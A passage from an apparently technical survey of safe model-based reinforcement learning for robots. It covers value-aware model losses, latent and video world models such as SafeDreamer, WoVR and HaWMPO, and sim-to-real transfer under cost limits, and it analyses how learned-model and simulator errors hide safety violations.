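Value-aware losses can also remove uncertainty that a safe controller needs. Suppose a manoeuvre leads to a state worth 0 half the time and 20 the other half. A model that draws outcomes with these odds has an average squared loss of 200, because its draws and the recorded outcomes vary independently. A model that always predicts a state worth 10 has a loss of 100. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this bias affects the usual sampled versions of the loss. Its correction subtracts the variance of the model's own draws, which gives both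 models a loss of 100.

In tests, the correction clearly improved results with a MuZero-style loss on simulated humanoids but made less difference on simulated dogs. On the humanoid tasks, the agent learned nothing useful from a value-aware loss unless it was combined with an ordinary prediction loss.

### Training the model and policy together

A third approach gives the model and the policy the same objective. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, run the policy in the model but replace the reward r, which must be positive, with

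r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log(T/T̂) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ).

The middle term penalizes transitions that the model makes more likely than they really are. If the model assigns probability 0.9 to a safe stop that happens 10% of the time, the penalty is log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. For any model and policy, the discounted sum of r̃ in the model provably never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's true expected reward, so changing either one to raise this lower bound also raises the guaranteed reward. Because T is unknown, a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from model-generated ones estimates the ratio.

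In a random environment, the model that maximizes this bound is not the true one. It makes each trajectory likely in proportion to its real probability times its total reward. Suppose a fast crossing succeeds 90% of the time with a reward of 10 and ends in a fall 10% of the time with a reward of 1. The model's probability of a fall is then

0.1 / (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.1%.

The penalty corrects for this optimism when the agent adds up reward, but nothing corrects the output of a cost predictor applied to the same rollouts. Falls would appear in its input about a ninth as often as they should.

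Eysenbach and colleagues also found that the penalty discouraged exploration and hurt performance on simulated robots, so their practical version trains the policy on the ordinary reward. That version no longer has the guarantee, though the model can still be optimistic. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's gripper before the gripper touched it. In another, it predicted that a running robot was more likely to stay upright after tripping than it really was. Relying on that prediction in a safety check would be dangerous.

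The method roughly matched MBPO, which trains its model by likelihood, on three locomotion tasks and beat it on all four manipulation tasks. VAML and a value-weighted likelihood both did poorly on one of the manipulation tasks. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) uses optimism more explicitly, adding a bias towards high reward to the likelihood to encourage exploration.

Wei and colleagues' remaining family, *differentiable planning*, works backwards from the result of planning. Optimal Model Design, for example, computes a value function Q inside the model and then adjusts the model to reduce

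( r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) )²

on real transitions, where V(s′) is the best value available from the next state according to Q. It too beat likelihood when the network was small or the state contained irrelevant variables.

### What a reward-trained model can leave out

Most papers in the survey measure success by reward and learning speed, which give little evidence of whether these losses would prevent violations. A model trained to predict only reward need not keep track of the robot's sideways position if progress towards the drop-off doesn't depend on it. It could place the robot in the middle of the dock at every step, predict every reward correctly, and still assign a cost of 0 to a path that runs through the strip. Wang and colleagues call this the difference between task sufficiency and safety sufficiency, and list MuZero and TD-MPC among the models that may omit facts relevant to safety.

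Using cost in the value-aware loss would address this directly. In the exact form of the simulation lemma, the hidden cost is an average of

Δ = E[V_c(s′)] under T − E[V_c(s′)] under T̂,

where V_c is the true remaining cost. A loss could therefore keep the likelihood and add a charge for underestimates only:

−log T̂(s′ | s, a) + β · max(0, Δ)²,

with β setting how much the charge counts. If the model predicts a stop 4 cm short of the strip, where the remaining cost is 0, and the robot really stops 2 cm inside, where it is 20, the charge is 400β. The same 6 cm error in the middle of the dock costs nothing extra.

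V_c is unknown and has to be estimated by a cost critic, which tends to underestimate it. If the critic estimates the remaining cost inside the strip as 4, the penalty falls from 400β to 16β, and if it estimates 0, the penalty disappears. The model would then be least accurate where the critic is already wrong. V_c also depends on what the robot does next, so the loss has to cover the policies the planner might choose as well as the one that collected the data.

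Even a correct V_c is enough only for limits on average cost. In *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) give an example in which an action produces a total reward anywhere from −2 to 2, averaging 0, while the model always predicts 0. The model is value-equivalent, but a risk-averse agent can't learn from it that the action is risky. They prove that value equivalence is enough only for objectives that depend on the average.

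The proposed remedy is to choose additional statistics of the total for the model to match. In three small problems, models that matched the total's average and the average of its square led to better results in the worst half of outcomes than value-equivalent models. If the constraint limits the probability of ever entering the strip, that probability would be the statistic to match.

### When the task or the limit changes

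The best argument for likelihood training is that it doesn't depend on the task. If the site manager widens the painted strip by a metre, an engineer can change the cost function and keep the dynamics model. A model trained around the old strip may treat positions half a metre and a metre and a half from it as equivalent, because neither used to have a cost. Wei and colleagues raise the same concern about reusing models with a built-in bias. However, they also report that TD-MPC agents, trained partly to predict values across 80 tasks, nearly doubled their performance on new tasks after fine-tuning.

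Experiments on a hydraulic excavator provide some support for reusing a learned model under a different control objective. *Precision at Speed* (2026) trained three dynamics models for 60 minutes each, each with a different objective, then froze them and tested each under all three objectives. All nine combinations kept the average path error near a centimetre on ordinary targets. The models differed only under the fastest objective, where the model trained with that objective was slightly more accurate. But all three objectives involved following a path, so switching between them is a smaller change than introducing a new safety limit.

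Whether a model can be reused also depends on where its training data came from. Lambert and colleagues took models trained while a cart balanced its pole near the centre of the track and used them to balance it elsewhere. This worked at nearby positions, but performance dropped at positions further out, where there was little training data. A model trained by likelihood can therefore be reused with a new limit only if its training data cover the places where that limit applies.

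## World models learned from images

When a robot navigates by camera, its world model compresses each image before making predictions, so those predictions cannot account for a hazard that the compression left out. The model's internal state can also drift until it no longer corresponds to any image the camera could produce. Both faults make the model underestimate safety violations, and they are hard to notice.

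### From camera image to latent state

Dreamer is the best-known family of agents that train in imagination from images. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes its model as a recurrent network combined with random variables. The recurrent part, h, carries the memory of past images and actions, and the random part, z, describes the present. At each step the model computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

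and then draws z in one of two ways. If the camera supplies an image, z comes from the *posterior*, a distribution that depends on both h and the image. If there is no image, z comes from the *prior*, which depends on h alone. Together, h and z form the *latent state*. Further networks predict the reward from it, and a decoder turns it back into an image.

Training on recordings adjusts all these networks together so that the decoded images resemble the recorded ones, the predicted rewards match the recorded rewards, and the prior comes close to the posterior. To train its policy, the agent starts from the latent state of a recorded image and uses no further images. The policy chooses an action, the model updates h and draws z from the prior, and the cycle repeats, typically for 15 steps. A critic estimates the reward beyond those steps. The VizDoom agent that learned to put out fireballs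 trained in an earlier model of this general kind.

### Drift that the pictures hide

The reward and cost predictors learn from posterior states, but in imagination their inputs come from the prior. Training brings the prior and posterior closer, but in the version of Dreamer that *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes, the loss has a floor of one nat, a unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence, so training doesn't correct a mismatch smaller than that. Suppose an image leaves no doubt that a pallet is present, but the prior gives the pallet a probability of only 37%. This adds −ln 0.37, or about one nat, to the divergence, so the mismatch can persist if the rest of the prediction is perfect.

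Random draws from the prior can also produce combinations of values that no image would. In *SafeDreamer*, z consists of 48 variables with 48 values each, which allows about 5 × 10⁸⁰ combinations, and the recordings can contain only a tiny fraction of them. Dreamer draws the variables independently once h is fixed. If two of them encode whether the pallet is there, and the prior gives each a 50% chance of indicating that it is, they contradict each other in half of all draws, and the next h then depends on the contradictory state.

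*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) measures this drift on 64 held-out trajectories as the distance between each latent state in a rollout and the state that the true observation would have produced at that moment. Distances are scaled so that 1 is the average distance between two unrelated states. The distance rose to nearly 1, so by the end the rollout's state was hardly closer to the correct one than a state picked at random.

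People can't read a latent state directly, so they check the decoded image, and a decoder trained on real images tends to produce realistic ones. Improving the decoded image also doesn't necessarily reduce drift. The remedy in the same study trains the decoder to handle rolled-out states. At a latent distance of 0.3, it cut the error of the decoded output from 0.38 to 0.28, but the states still drifted to nearly the distance between unrelated states.

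### Hazards missing from the latent state

A latent state can omit a hazard even at the first step, before any drift. Many agents use images of 64 × 64 pixels (4,096 in total), in which a steel bolt on the loading dock might cover four pixels. If the decoded image omits the bolt and each of those pixels is wrong by half the brightness range, the squared error is 4 × 0.5² = 1. An error of 1/64 of the range in every pixel of the image, which few people would notice, also gives a squared error of 1. The reconstruction loss therefore penalizes the network little for leaving out the bolt.

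*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) reports a test with a ball in a maze and a block at a random position. The block was visible in the images, but the planner's latent state preserved it poorly. The researchers divided the latent space into cells and found that almost every safe action shared a cell with a hazardous one. A safety filter that works from those cells has to accept both actions or reject both. Training the model to also predict the safety label did not solve the problem. A separate latent state for safety preserved the block, and fewer than half of the safe actions then shared a cell with a hazardous one.

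Sometimes the images themselves don't show the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a simulated vehicle could overheat in a hot region, but an ordinary camera showed the overheating only after the vehicle had left. The safety controller trained on those images kept the vehicle in the hot region, where no failure was visible. With an infrared camera added, the controller drove the vehicle out before it overheated. A more accurate model of the vehicle's dynamics would not have helped, because the missing information was about the vehicle's temperature.

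Safety filters built on a latent state inherit these gaps unless something corrects their estimates while the robot runs. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that these filters rely on imagined futures both in training and when making decisions.

### SafeDreamer and near-zero cost

*SafeDreamer* adds a cost limit to the Dreamer design. Its cost predictor and cost critic take the latent state as input. One version plans at run time with the same kind of sampling planner that Ma and colleagues used. It draws 500 sequences of 15 actions and refines them over six rounds. Another version trains a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts and adjusts the weight on cost during training.

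To check a plan against the cost limit, the planner multiplies the plan's average predicted cost per step by the length of the episode. Over 1,000 steps, a prediction of 0.003 per step adds up to 3. The networks can output small positive costs even in safe states, so a limit of zero could rule out every plan. The researchers therefore set the limit at 2.0 for tasks with camera images, which allows for a false cost of 0.002 per step but also allows two unsafe steps per episode.

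The main tests used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding obstacles. Across five tasks with camera input, the version that trains a policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method based on Dreamer, with 94.3% less cost. The same version also did well on two driving tasks, in comparison with a DreamerV3 agent that ignores cost:

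| Task | DreamerV3, reward | DreamerV3, cost | SafeDreamer, reward | SafeDreamer, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | 775.1 | 580.1 | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | 32.2 | 56.4 | 25.3 | 0.43 |

These costs come from the benchmark's own simulator, not the learned model, so they limit how much the model can underestimate a policy's cost. If predicted cost is never negative, the hidden cost C(π) − Ĉ(π) cannot exceed the true cost C(π). When the true cost is near zero, the model can therefore underestimate it only slightly.

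It tells us much less about other policies. A policy that keeps well clear of obstacles doesn't test the model's predictions near them. The agent had also trained for two million steps in the same simulator, where it could learn from its collisions. Each evaluation had only ten episodes, and a policy that hit something in one episode out of 20 would get through ten without a collision about 60% of the time.

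The researchers also ran ablations, removing or changing one component at a time. Cost did not fall when they removed the image-reconstruction loss, and it was lower with a larger z. Both results suggest that the information in the latent state limits how safe the policy can become. However, even a planner that used the true simulator instead of a learned model struggled to avoid moving obstacles in the button task, because it looked only 15 steps ahead and had no cost critic.

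### Imagined reward and familiar states

When an agent rarely receives a reward, it has little data for correcting the imagined rewards its world model produces. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) measured this effect with DreamerV3 on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze and earns almost no reward until it reaches the goal. After 500,000 steps, the average imagined reward was 1.50, about 50 times the average of 0.030 in the stored real data. With a denser reward, the gap between imagined and real rewards stayed below 0.05.

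This is one small study by an independent researcher, with five training runs on the main task. The ratio was already about 50 after 100,000 steps, while the absolute gap grew from about 0.10 to 1.47. A widening gap is consistent with model exploitation but does not establish it, because the model kept changing during training and the stored data included runs of older policies. Khassanov also reports that the divergence between posterior and prior collapsed about 50,000 steps before the reward gap appeared, with a correlation of −0.91, but any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. The 14-fold reduction in the gap from the study's proposed remedies is a prediction, not a measurement.

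Another approach is to keep the policy from learning in states that are unfamiliar to the model. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues train five small networks to predict the next encoded image and use their disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. Disagreement normally rises with the length of a rollout, so they compare each state with others at the same depth and flag it if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the running average. They discard a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged.

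On a highway task in the driving simulator CARLA, this method raised DreamerV3's reward from 375 to 476 and the distance driven from 391 to 502 metres. Crash intensity also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064, but intensity per metre hardly changed (from 6.3 to 6.1), so the car did not drive noticeably more safely.

The task had no cost budget, and the filter wasn't designed to enforce one. A single impossible step, such as a jump across the ledge, is less than a quarter of a 15-step rollout. If all the rollouts become less reliable together, the running average also rises, and the filter still passes most of them. Liu and colleagues also reward the agent for seeking disagreement, which improves the model but would be a poor incentive near a real ledge.

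### How a false success earns a reward

World-VLA-Loop is one of several systems that use a video generator as a robot arm's world model. The arm's policy chooses a short sequence of actions, then receives generated frames in place of camera images. In World-VLA-Loop, the arm learned to move in front of a cube instead of pushing it properly.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, use the word *hallucination* for a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes. Their example is a grasp that succeeds in the generated frames but fails on the real robot. If most training recordings of a closing gripper end with the object held firmly, the model is likely to generate a successful grasp even when the gripper is a centimetre out of place.

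A separate classifier then examines the generated frames and gives a reward of 1 when it detects success. Training ignores everything after the first detection, so one false detection is enough to reward a failed rollout. If the classifier wrongly detected success in one frame in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, a failed rollout of 500 frames would earn the reward 39% of the time.

The training algorithm magnifies such a mistake. WoVR and the two related methods below all use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which runs several rollouts from the same starting image and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose seven of eight rollouts fail, and the eighth shows a success that would not happen in reality. The false success scores about +2.5 and each failure about −0.35, so the policy shifts strongly towards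 the actions that produced the false success.

### WoVR

Jiang and colleagues, who released WoVR in February 2026, start from a video generator with about five billion parameters and condition it on the robot's actions. They keep the first real frame of each episode in the generator's input throughout, because without it objects shifted and sometimes disappeared in long rollouts. If a missing object were an obstacle, the model would also fail to predict constraint violations involving it. They also start some rollouts from recorded frames near the point where the policy usually fails, so the model has fewer frames to generate before that point.

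Even so, the policy's success rate inside the video model could keep rising while its real success rate lagged behind. As in World-VLA-Loop, they therefore refitted the generator partway through training with real runs of the improved policy, and this brought the two rates closer together.

WoVR was tested mainly on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, with the simulator standing in for reality. Each method started from a policy trained on one demonstration per task and was allowed 2,500 simulator trajectories per group of ten tasks. WoVR raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that treats the video model as an ordinary simulator, reached 50.9%, and reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO reached 44.6%.

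Most of WoVR's gain did not depend on retraining the generator. On two of the four task groups, the full method raised success from 50.0% to 82.5%. A version that used the same amount of data, all from the original policy, reached 77.5%, and one without the mid-task starts reached 79.7%.

The policies also improved on two physical arms, each with three tasks and 30 trials per task:

| Robot | Successes before training | After WMPO | After WoVR |
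|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda | 46 of 90 | 58 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| AgileX Piper | 14 of 90 | 17 of 90 | 26 of 90 |

The gain on the Franka arm is too large to be explained by chance. The Piper arm, which has noisier control, still failed in more than two-thirds of its trials.

### WoVR+ and longer tasks

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to policies that use three cameras at once. On six tasks with two physical robot arms, average success rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, with 20 trials per task.

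They also compared success in the video model with success on the real robot for six combinations of task and policy, with 120 runs of each kind. The two success rates had a correlation of 0.97, so the model is useful for judging which policies do better. But a correlation doesn't reveal a constant error, since a model that added 20 percentage points to every success rate would still have a correlation of exactly 1.

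For long tasks, Zhou and colleagues did find errors in one direction. Packing a phone into a box takes about 700 control steps in four stages. When the video model generated the whole task in one run, it increasingly overestimated how often the later stages would succeed. Restarting it from a recorded image at the start of each stage gave estimates closer to the real success rates.

They then trained policies in several ways and ran each on the whole task 20 times:

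| Training inside the video model | Phones packed in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Whole task, reward only at the end | 10 |
| Whole task, reward after each stage | 11 |
| Starts near a common point of failure, as in WoVR | 10 |
| Starts at each stage, as often as the policy reached it | 4 |
| Starts at each stage equally often | 15 |

The runs in the last two rows used equally short predictions, so prediction length cannot explain their different success rates. The most likely cause is how much practice the policy got at each stage. When practice started from each stage in proportion to how often the policy reached it, the policy completed the final stage in only 4 of 18 attempts, compared with 15 of 16 when all stages got equal practice.

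### HaWMPO's discount for doubtful video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, a study from September 2026, use the same kind of video model as WoVR but lower the reward for doubtful footage. A network examines eight generated frames together with the actions and outputs a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. The reward R then becomes

(1 − αH) · R,

where α sets the strength of the discount. To train the network, they generated clips from recorded actions and compared them with what the camera had really recorded, using depth, motion and visual features. A rating of image quality also counted for a quarter of the target score.

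People labelled 50 clips, 18 of them as hallucinated. In pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful clip, the network gave the hallucinated clip the higher score 94% of the time. Poor image quality identified the hallucinated clip in only 31% of pairs, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the faithful ones.

HaWMPO raised average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks from 48.7% to 63.7%. A version of WoVR that never retrained its video model averaged 60.9% and beat HaWMPO on one group, 64.0% to 61.6%. Raising α from 0.3 to 1 brought HaWMPO to 66.2% on that group, but a designer would need real success rates to choose the value. On a physical G1 robot, HaWMPO raised successes from 27 to 32 out of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

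GRPO's scoring also cancels the discount where it would help most, when a false success is the only success in its group of eight. Lowering its reward from 1 to 0.76 lowers the group's standard deviation in the same proportion, so its score stays at about +2.5. The discount matters only when the group contains another success. With one real and one false success, both would score +1.6 without the discount. With α = 0.3 and H = 0.8, the real one scores +1.9 and the false one +1.3, so training still favours the false success, but less strongly.

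### Task success and constraint cost

WoVR, WoVR+ and HaWMPO measure whether the robot completes its task, but none sets a cost budget or reports constraint violations. A trial of putting a banana on a plate can count as a success even if the arm knocked something over on the way. Higher success rates show that training in these video models can teach useful behaviour, but not whether the arms became safer or more dangerous.

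A version with a safety limit would need a second classifier to detect unsafe events in the generated frames. The dangerous error would then be a video that omits a collision, and optimization would favour the rollouts where this happened. Applying HaWMPO's discount to cost would worsen the problem, because multiplying a predicted cost by 1 − αH reduces it most where the video is least reliable. The safe version would have to increase the predicted cost there instead.

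## From simulator to physical robot

Objects don't vanish from a hand-built physics simulator as they can from generated video, but the simulator's designer has to supply values for properties such as friction and motor strength, and decide which physical effects to leave out. The difference between the simulator's behaviour and the physical system's is called the *sim-to-real gap*. A policy can exploit this gap as it exploits errors in a learned model.

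### Errors that use up a safety margin

Friction is the simplest case. A robot braking from 2 metres per second stops in about 34 cm if the friction coefficient is 0.6 and in 68 cm if it is 0.3. If its policy learned to brake at the last moment in a simulator that used 0.6, the real robot would run 34 cm into the painted strip on a floor where the coefficient is 0.3.

A delay of 100 milliseconds between the command and the brakes adds another 20 cm. When steering, a robot that corrects its offset from a line at a rate of 5 per second shrinks that offset by about two-thirds every 0.2 seconds if there is no delay. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, it swings past the line before settling, and above about 310 milliseconds, each swing is larger than the last.

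Motor errors can cause harm whether the real motor is weaker or stronger than simulated, because a weaker motor lengthens the braking distance and a stronger one makes the robot overshoot. Contact is harder to simulate accurately, because small differences determine whether a foot grips or slips. Effects that the simulator omits are harder still, because no setting of its parameters reproduces them.

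Some errors in a simulator's parameters hardly affect a policy's performance. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, changed one parameter at a time in simulations of a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator performed poorly when ball mass, friction or action delay changed, but changing the radius of a motor gear had little effect on any policy.

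### A robot that learned exact right angles

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1992 warning that programs developed on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones. To test this, they built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, from measurements of its motors and sensors. They then used artificial evolution to breed small neural networks that controlled the simulated robot. One task was to drive fast and straight around an arena without hitting obstacles, and the other was to approach a lamp.

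They ran evolution five times per task at each of three noise levels, loaded the results onto the real robot, and scored by eye how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles (out of 10) | Match when seeking light (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

In a simulator without noise, one controller learned to circle the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. It could ignore the sensors on one side because the simulated robot never strayed from this path. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off course and hit objects on the side where it ignored the sensors.

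With too much noise in the simulator, controllers could also evolve to rely on it. One light-seeker's two sensors both gave weak readings when it faced the lamp, so it moved forward only when random noise raised both readings at once. On the real robot, which had less noise, it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. The scores are subjective and come from few runs, but these two failures have clear causes. The second is a reason not to treat extra noise as a safety margin.

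Experiments like these count as early forms of domain randomization, the practice of varying the simulator during training. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), the idea predates deep learning, contrary to common belief. Recent methods differ mainly by changing the simulator's parameters directly.

### Simulation optimization bias

Training in several simulators leaves a further problem, because the policy can fit the particular simulators that the designer happened to draw. Let ξ stand for a simulator's parameters, drawn at random from a distribution, and let Ĵₙ(π) be a policy's average reward over n sampled simulators. Muratore and colleagues define the *simulation optimization bias* as

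E[ max Ĵₙ(π) ] − max E[ J(π, ξ) ] ≥ 0,

where both maxima are over policies. The first term is the best score that training can reach in the sampled simulators, averaged over possible samples. The second is the best score that any single policy can reach across the whole distribution. The difference is never negative, for much the same reason as in the optimizer's curse.

Suppose half of all floors are dry and half are wet. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 on a dry floor and −4 on a wet one, an average of 3, while driving slowly always earns 4. The slow policy is therefore better on average, but a designer who happens to sample mostly simulators with dry floors will choose the fast one.

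| Simulators sampled | Average score of the winning policy in the sample | Its average reward over all floors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 4.48 | 3.62 |
| 100 | 4.02 | 3.93 |

Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias never grows, on average, as the number of simulators increases. Their algorithm, SPOTA, uses this to decide when to stop training. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators and then retrains copies of it on fresh sets. If the copies do much better than the candidate on those fresh sets, the candidate has overfitted, and SPOTA starts again with more simulators. Training stops when a statistical upper limit on the candidate's shortfall is below a chosen threshold.

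Policies trained only on the manufacturer's parameter values solved a ball-balancer task and a cart-pole task in simulation. On the physical machines, each policy had 40 attempts with the ball-balancer and ten with the cart-pole. The policies trained on the manufacturer's values succeeded in just two ball-balancer trials and no cart-pole trials, while policies trained in randomized simulators worked in most cases.

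The theory assumes that the real machine comes from the same distribution as the simulators. If the real floor is icier than any sampled floor, the robot can slide off the ledge even when the bias is almost zero. SPOTA also limits only the loss of reward and has no cost budget.

### Averaging the cost over simulators

With a budget, domain randomization becomes

maximize E[ J(π, ξ) ] subject to E[ C(π, ξ) ] ≤ d,

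where both averages run over the simulators. A policy can satisfy this and be dangerous in some of them. If nine simulators in ten have a dry floor, where a policy costs 0, and the tenth has a wet floor, where it costs 40, the average cost is 4. That is within a budget of 5, but the real dock has only one floor, and if it is wet the cost is 40.

Requiring the policy to meet the budget in every simulator would fix that example, but it still wouldn't guarantee safety. As and colleagues prove this with a problem that has only three states. From the start, the agent moves either to a state that pays a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step forever, or to one that pays nothing. It has two actions:

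| | Chance of the costly state, every simulator | Chance of the costly state, reality |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | ½ + ε | ½ + 2ε |
| Action 2 | ½ | ½ + ε |

The budget is (½ + ε)γ/(1 − γ), exactly the cost of action 1 in the simulators. Action 1 also earns more reward than action 2, so training always selects it. In reality, action 1's cost is (½ + 2ε)γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the budget however small ε is, and only action 2 is safe.

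The violation shrinks as the simulators improve. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the budget is 50.49 and the real cost is 51.48, an excess of 0.99. With ε = 0.0001, the excess is about 0.01. A small margin in the budget would have prevented either violation, if the designer had known how large to make it. Drawing more simulators would not have helped, because all the simulators in the example are identical and have the same error.

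### A bound that uses physical distance

As and colleagues then bound the real cost. Write C(π) for it and C(π, ξ) for the cost in simulator ξ. Their result is

C(π) ≤ E[ C(π, ξ) ] + γL/(1 − γ) × E[ W(s, a) ].

The first term on the right is the average cost in simulation, which the designer can measure. W is the *Wasserstein distance* between the simulated and real next states, which is the average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. If the simulated and real next states are each a single position, 1 mm apart, W is 1 mm, whereas the total variation distance would be 1. The average of W covers only the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulators, so simulator errors elsewhere do not affect it.

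L is the largest change in the true remaining cost per unit of distance between two states. If moving the robot 10 cm towards the ledge raises the remaining cost by at most 2, L is 20 per metre. At γ = 0.99, an average error of 1 mm can make the model underestimate the cost by up to 1.98, and an error of 1 cm by up to 19.8. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears once in this bound and twice in the simulation lemma, but this bound is not necessarily tighter, because L can also grow with the effective horizon.

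Neither L nor W is known before the robot runs. SPiDR therefore runs each action in n randomized simulators, adds up the variances of the predicted next-state variables, and charges for the result:

cost used in training = c(s, a) + λ · variance.

The proof that the trained policy is safe assumes a penalty based on the true worst-case W. A second proof relates W to the variance, but it assumes that reality is close to the simulators' average and that the simulators' predictions never fully agree. Even then, its bound on W includes a term for the remaining mismatch, which adding more simulators doesn't eliminate. The penalty must also leave at least one policy within budget.

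The designer still has to choose λ. As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, then lowering it on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the starting value is high enough, the first deployment is safe without any real data, but the later, less cautious policies depend on real trials.

### A race car and a quadruped

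Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met their cost limits in simulation but broke them on As and colleagues' race car and four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a target, with one cost for hitting obstacles, which rose with the car's kinetic energy, and another for leaving the arena. The Go1 had to follow speed and turning commands, with a cost of 1 whenever any joint came too close to the end of its range.

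SPiDR stayed within budget on both robots. Repeating the Go1 experiment with a different training algorithm showed the same difference between SPiDR and domain randomization. SPiDR's caution didn't reduce the car's reward. Domain randomization earned less on the car because its faster policies often overshot the target.

But the car had only five trials and the Go1 only ten, so a rare failure could easily have gone unseen. A policy that crashes in one run out of ten would complete five trials without crashing 59% of the time. Ten runs without a fall are consistent with a fall rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. A few trials are still enough to reveal a frequent failure, so the large violations under domain randomization are more convincing than the absence of violations under SPiDR.

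On the Go1, SPiDR beat RAMU, an earlier method for safe training under model error, by an even wider margin. SPiDR completed every trial, while RAMU followed the commands in about 12% and fell in the rest. But RAMU trained in a single simulator with default settings, and As and colleagues think the lack of randomization was probably the main reason it fell. The two methods performed similarly on four standard simulated tasks, so the Go1 result is weak evidence of how RAMU would perform if trained in randomized simulators.

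They also tested two simpler remedies for the car. In simulation, they widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but domain randomization still exceeded the budget. They then trained policies in simulation with stricter budgets of 7.5 and 0 and ran them on the real car. This lowered the real cost, but not enough, partly because the training algorithm couldn't find a policy with zero cost. A stricter budget also applies the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR adds more where the simulators' predictions differ. In a simulated cart-pole task, for example, the predictions differed most when the pole was nearly upright, where a small push determines which way it falls.

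On three simulated walking and running tasks, SPiDR met the safety constraint with eight or more simulators per step, and using up to 32 made training only slightly longer. These tests used a second simulator with different parameters in place of a real robot, so eight may not be enough on hardware. In a simulated version of the car task, the training simulator left out the forces between tyres and ground, while the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only method tested on that task that met the constraint.

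### Training for the worst simulator

An older approach replaces the average cost with the highest:

maximize reward subject to C(π, ξ) ≤ d for every simulator ξ in a chosen set.

In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020), Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues tried this on simulated robots. The agent acts in one standard simulator, but at every step the algorithm also computes the next state in three altered versions, such as one with a longer or heavier pole. The critic learns from whichever next state has the highest estimated future constraint cost. One version of the method, R3C, also uses the lowest estimated reward.

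The policies were tested in nine or ten further versions of each task. R3C reduced the average excess over the cost limit across six tasks from 0.18 to 0.10 with one base algorithm and from 0.19 to 0.10 with another. It also earned more reward than training without any robustness. The remaining excess is large relative to the limit, which was 0.1 or 0.115 on four of the tasks. On one task, the policy kept its cost far below the limit, which suggests that it was too cautious.

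Guarding against the worst of three simulators helps only if at least one of them is as bad as reality or worse. It would make no difference in the three-state counterexample.

### Learning on the real robot

Data from the running robot can show where the simulators were wrong. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained policies in randomized simulation and then continued training them on a KUKA industrial arm. The arm had to use two joints to reach a target and hold its position. An episode ended with a cost if either joint reached its safety limit, set at 80 degrees for one joint and 150 for the other.

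The stiffness and damping of the joints varied from 10 to 1,000 across the simulators, but the policies still hit the joint limits on the real arm for some targets. Continuing to train for reward alone made this worse. The arm learned to move faster, overshot the target and ran into the limits, and it didn't recover with more training.

Violations fell when the researchers trained for both reward and cost, under a limit ten times stricter than in simulation. The arm lost some reward because it approached difficult targets more slowly or stayed away from them. But policies that adapted freely to one target got worse at the others. The full method, SCDA, reduces this decline by penalizing changes to the network parameters that mattered most in simulation. It was the only variant that improved combined reward and cost across all targets, though it adapted more slowly when the original policy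 was unsafe.

On a grasping task, SCDA raised the success rate on the real arm from 20% to 60% and reduced the average collision cost from 0.1 to zero. These figures cover only five training runs. Adaptation took 100 real episodes per target, and some of them included violations. An arm that stops itself at a software limit can tolerate these violations, but a robot beside a ledge would need a similar stop that works every time. Josifovski and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect when real conditions have moved outside the range of the simulators.

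### Testing a policy before it leaves the simulator

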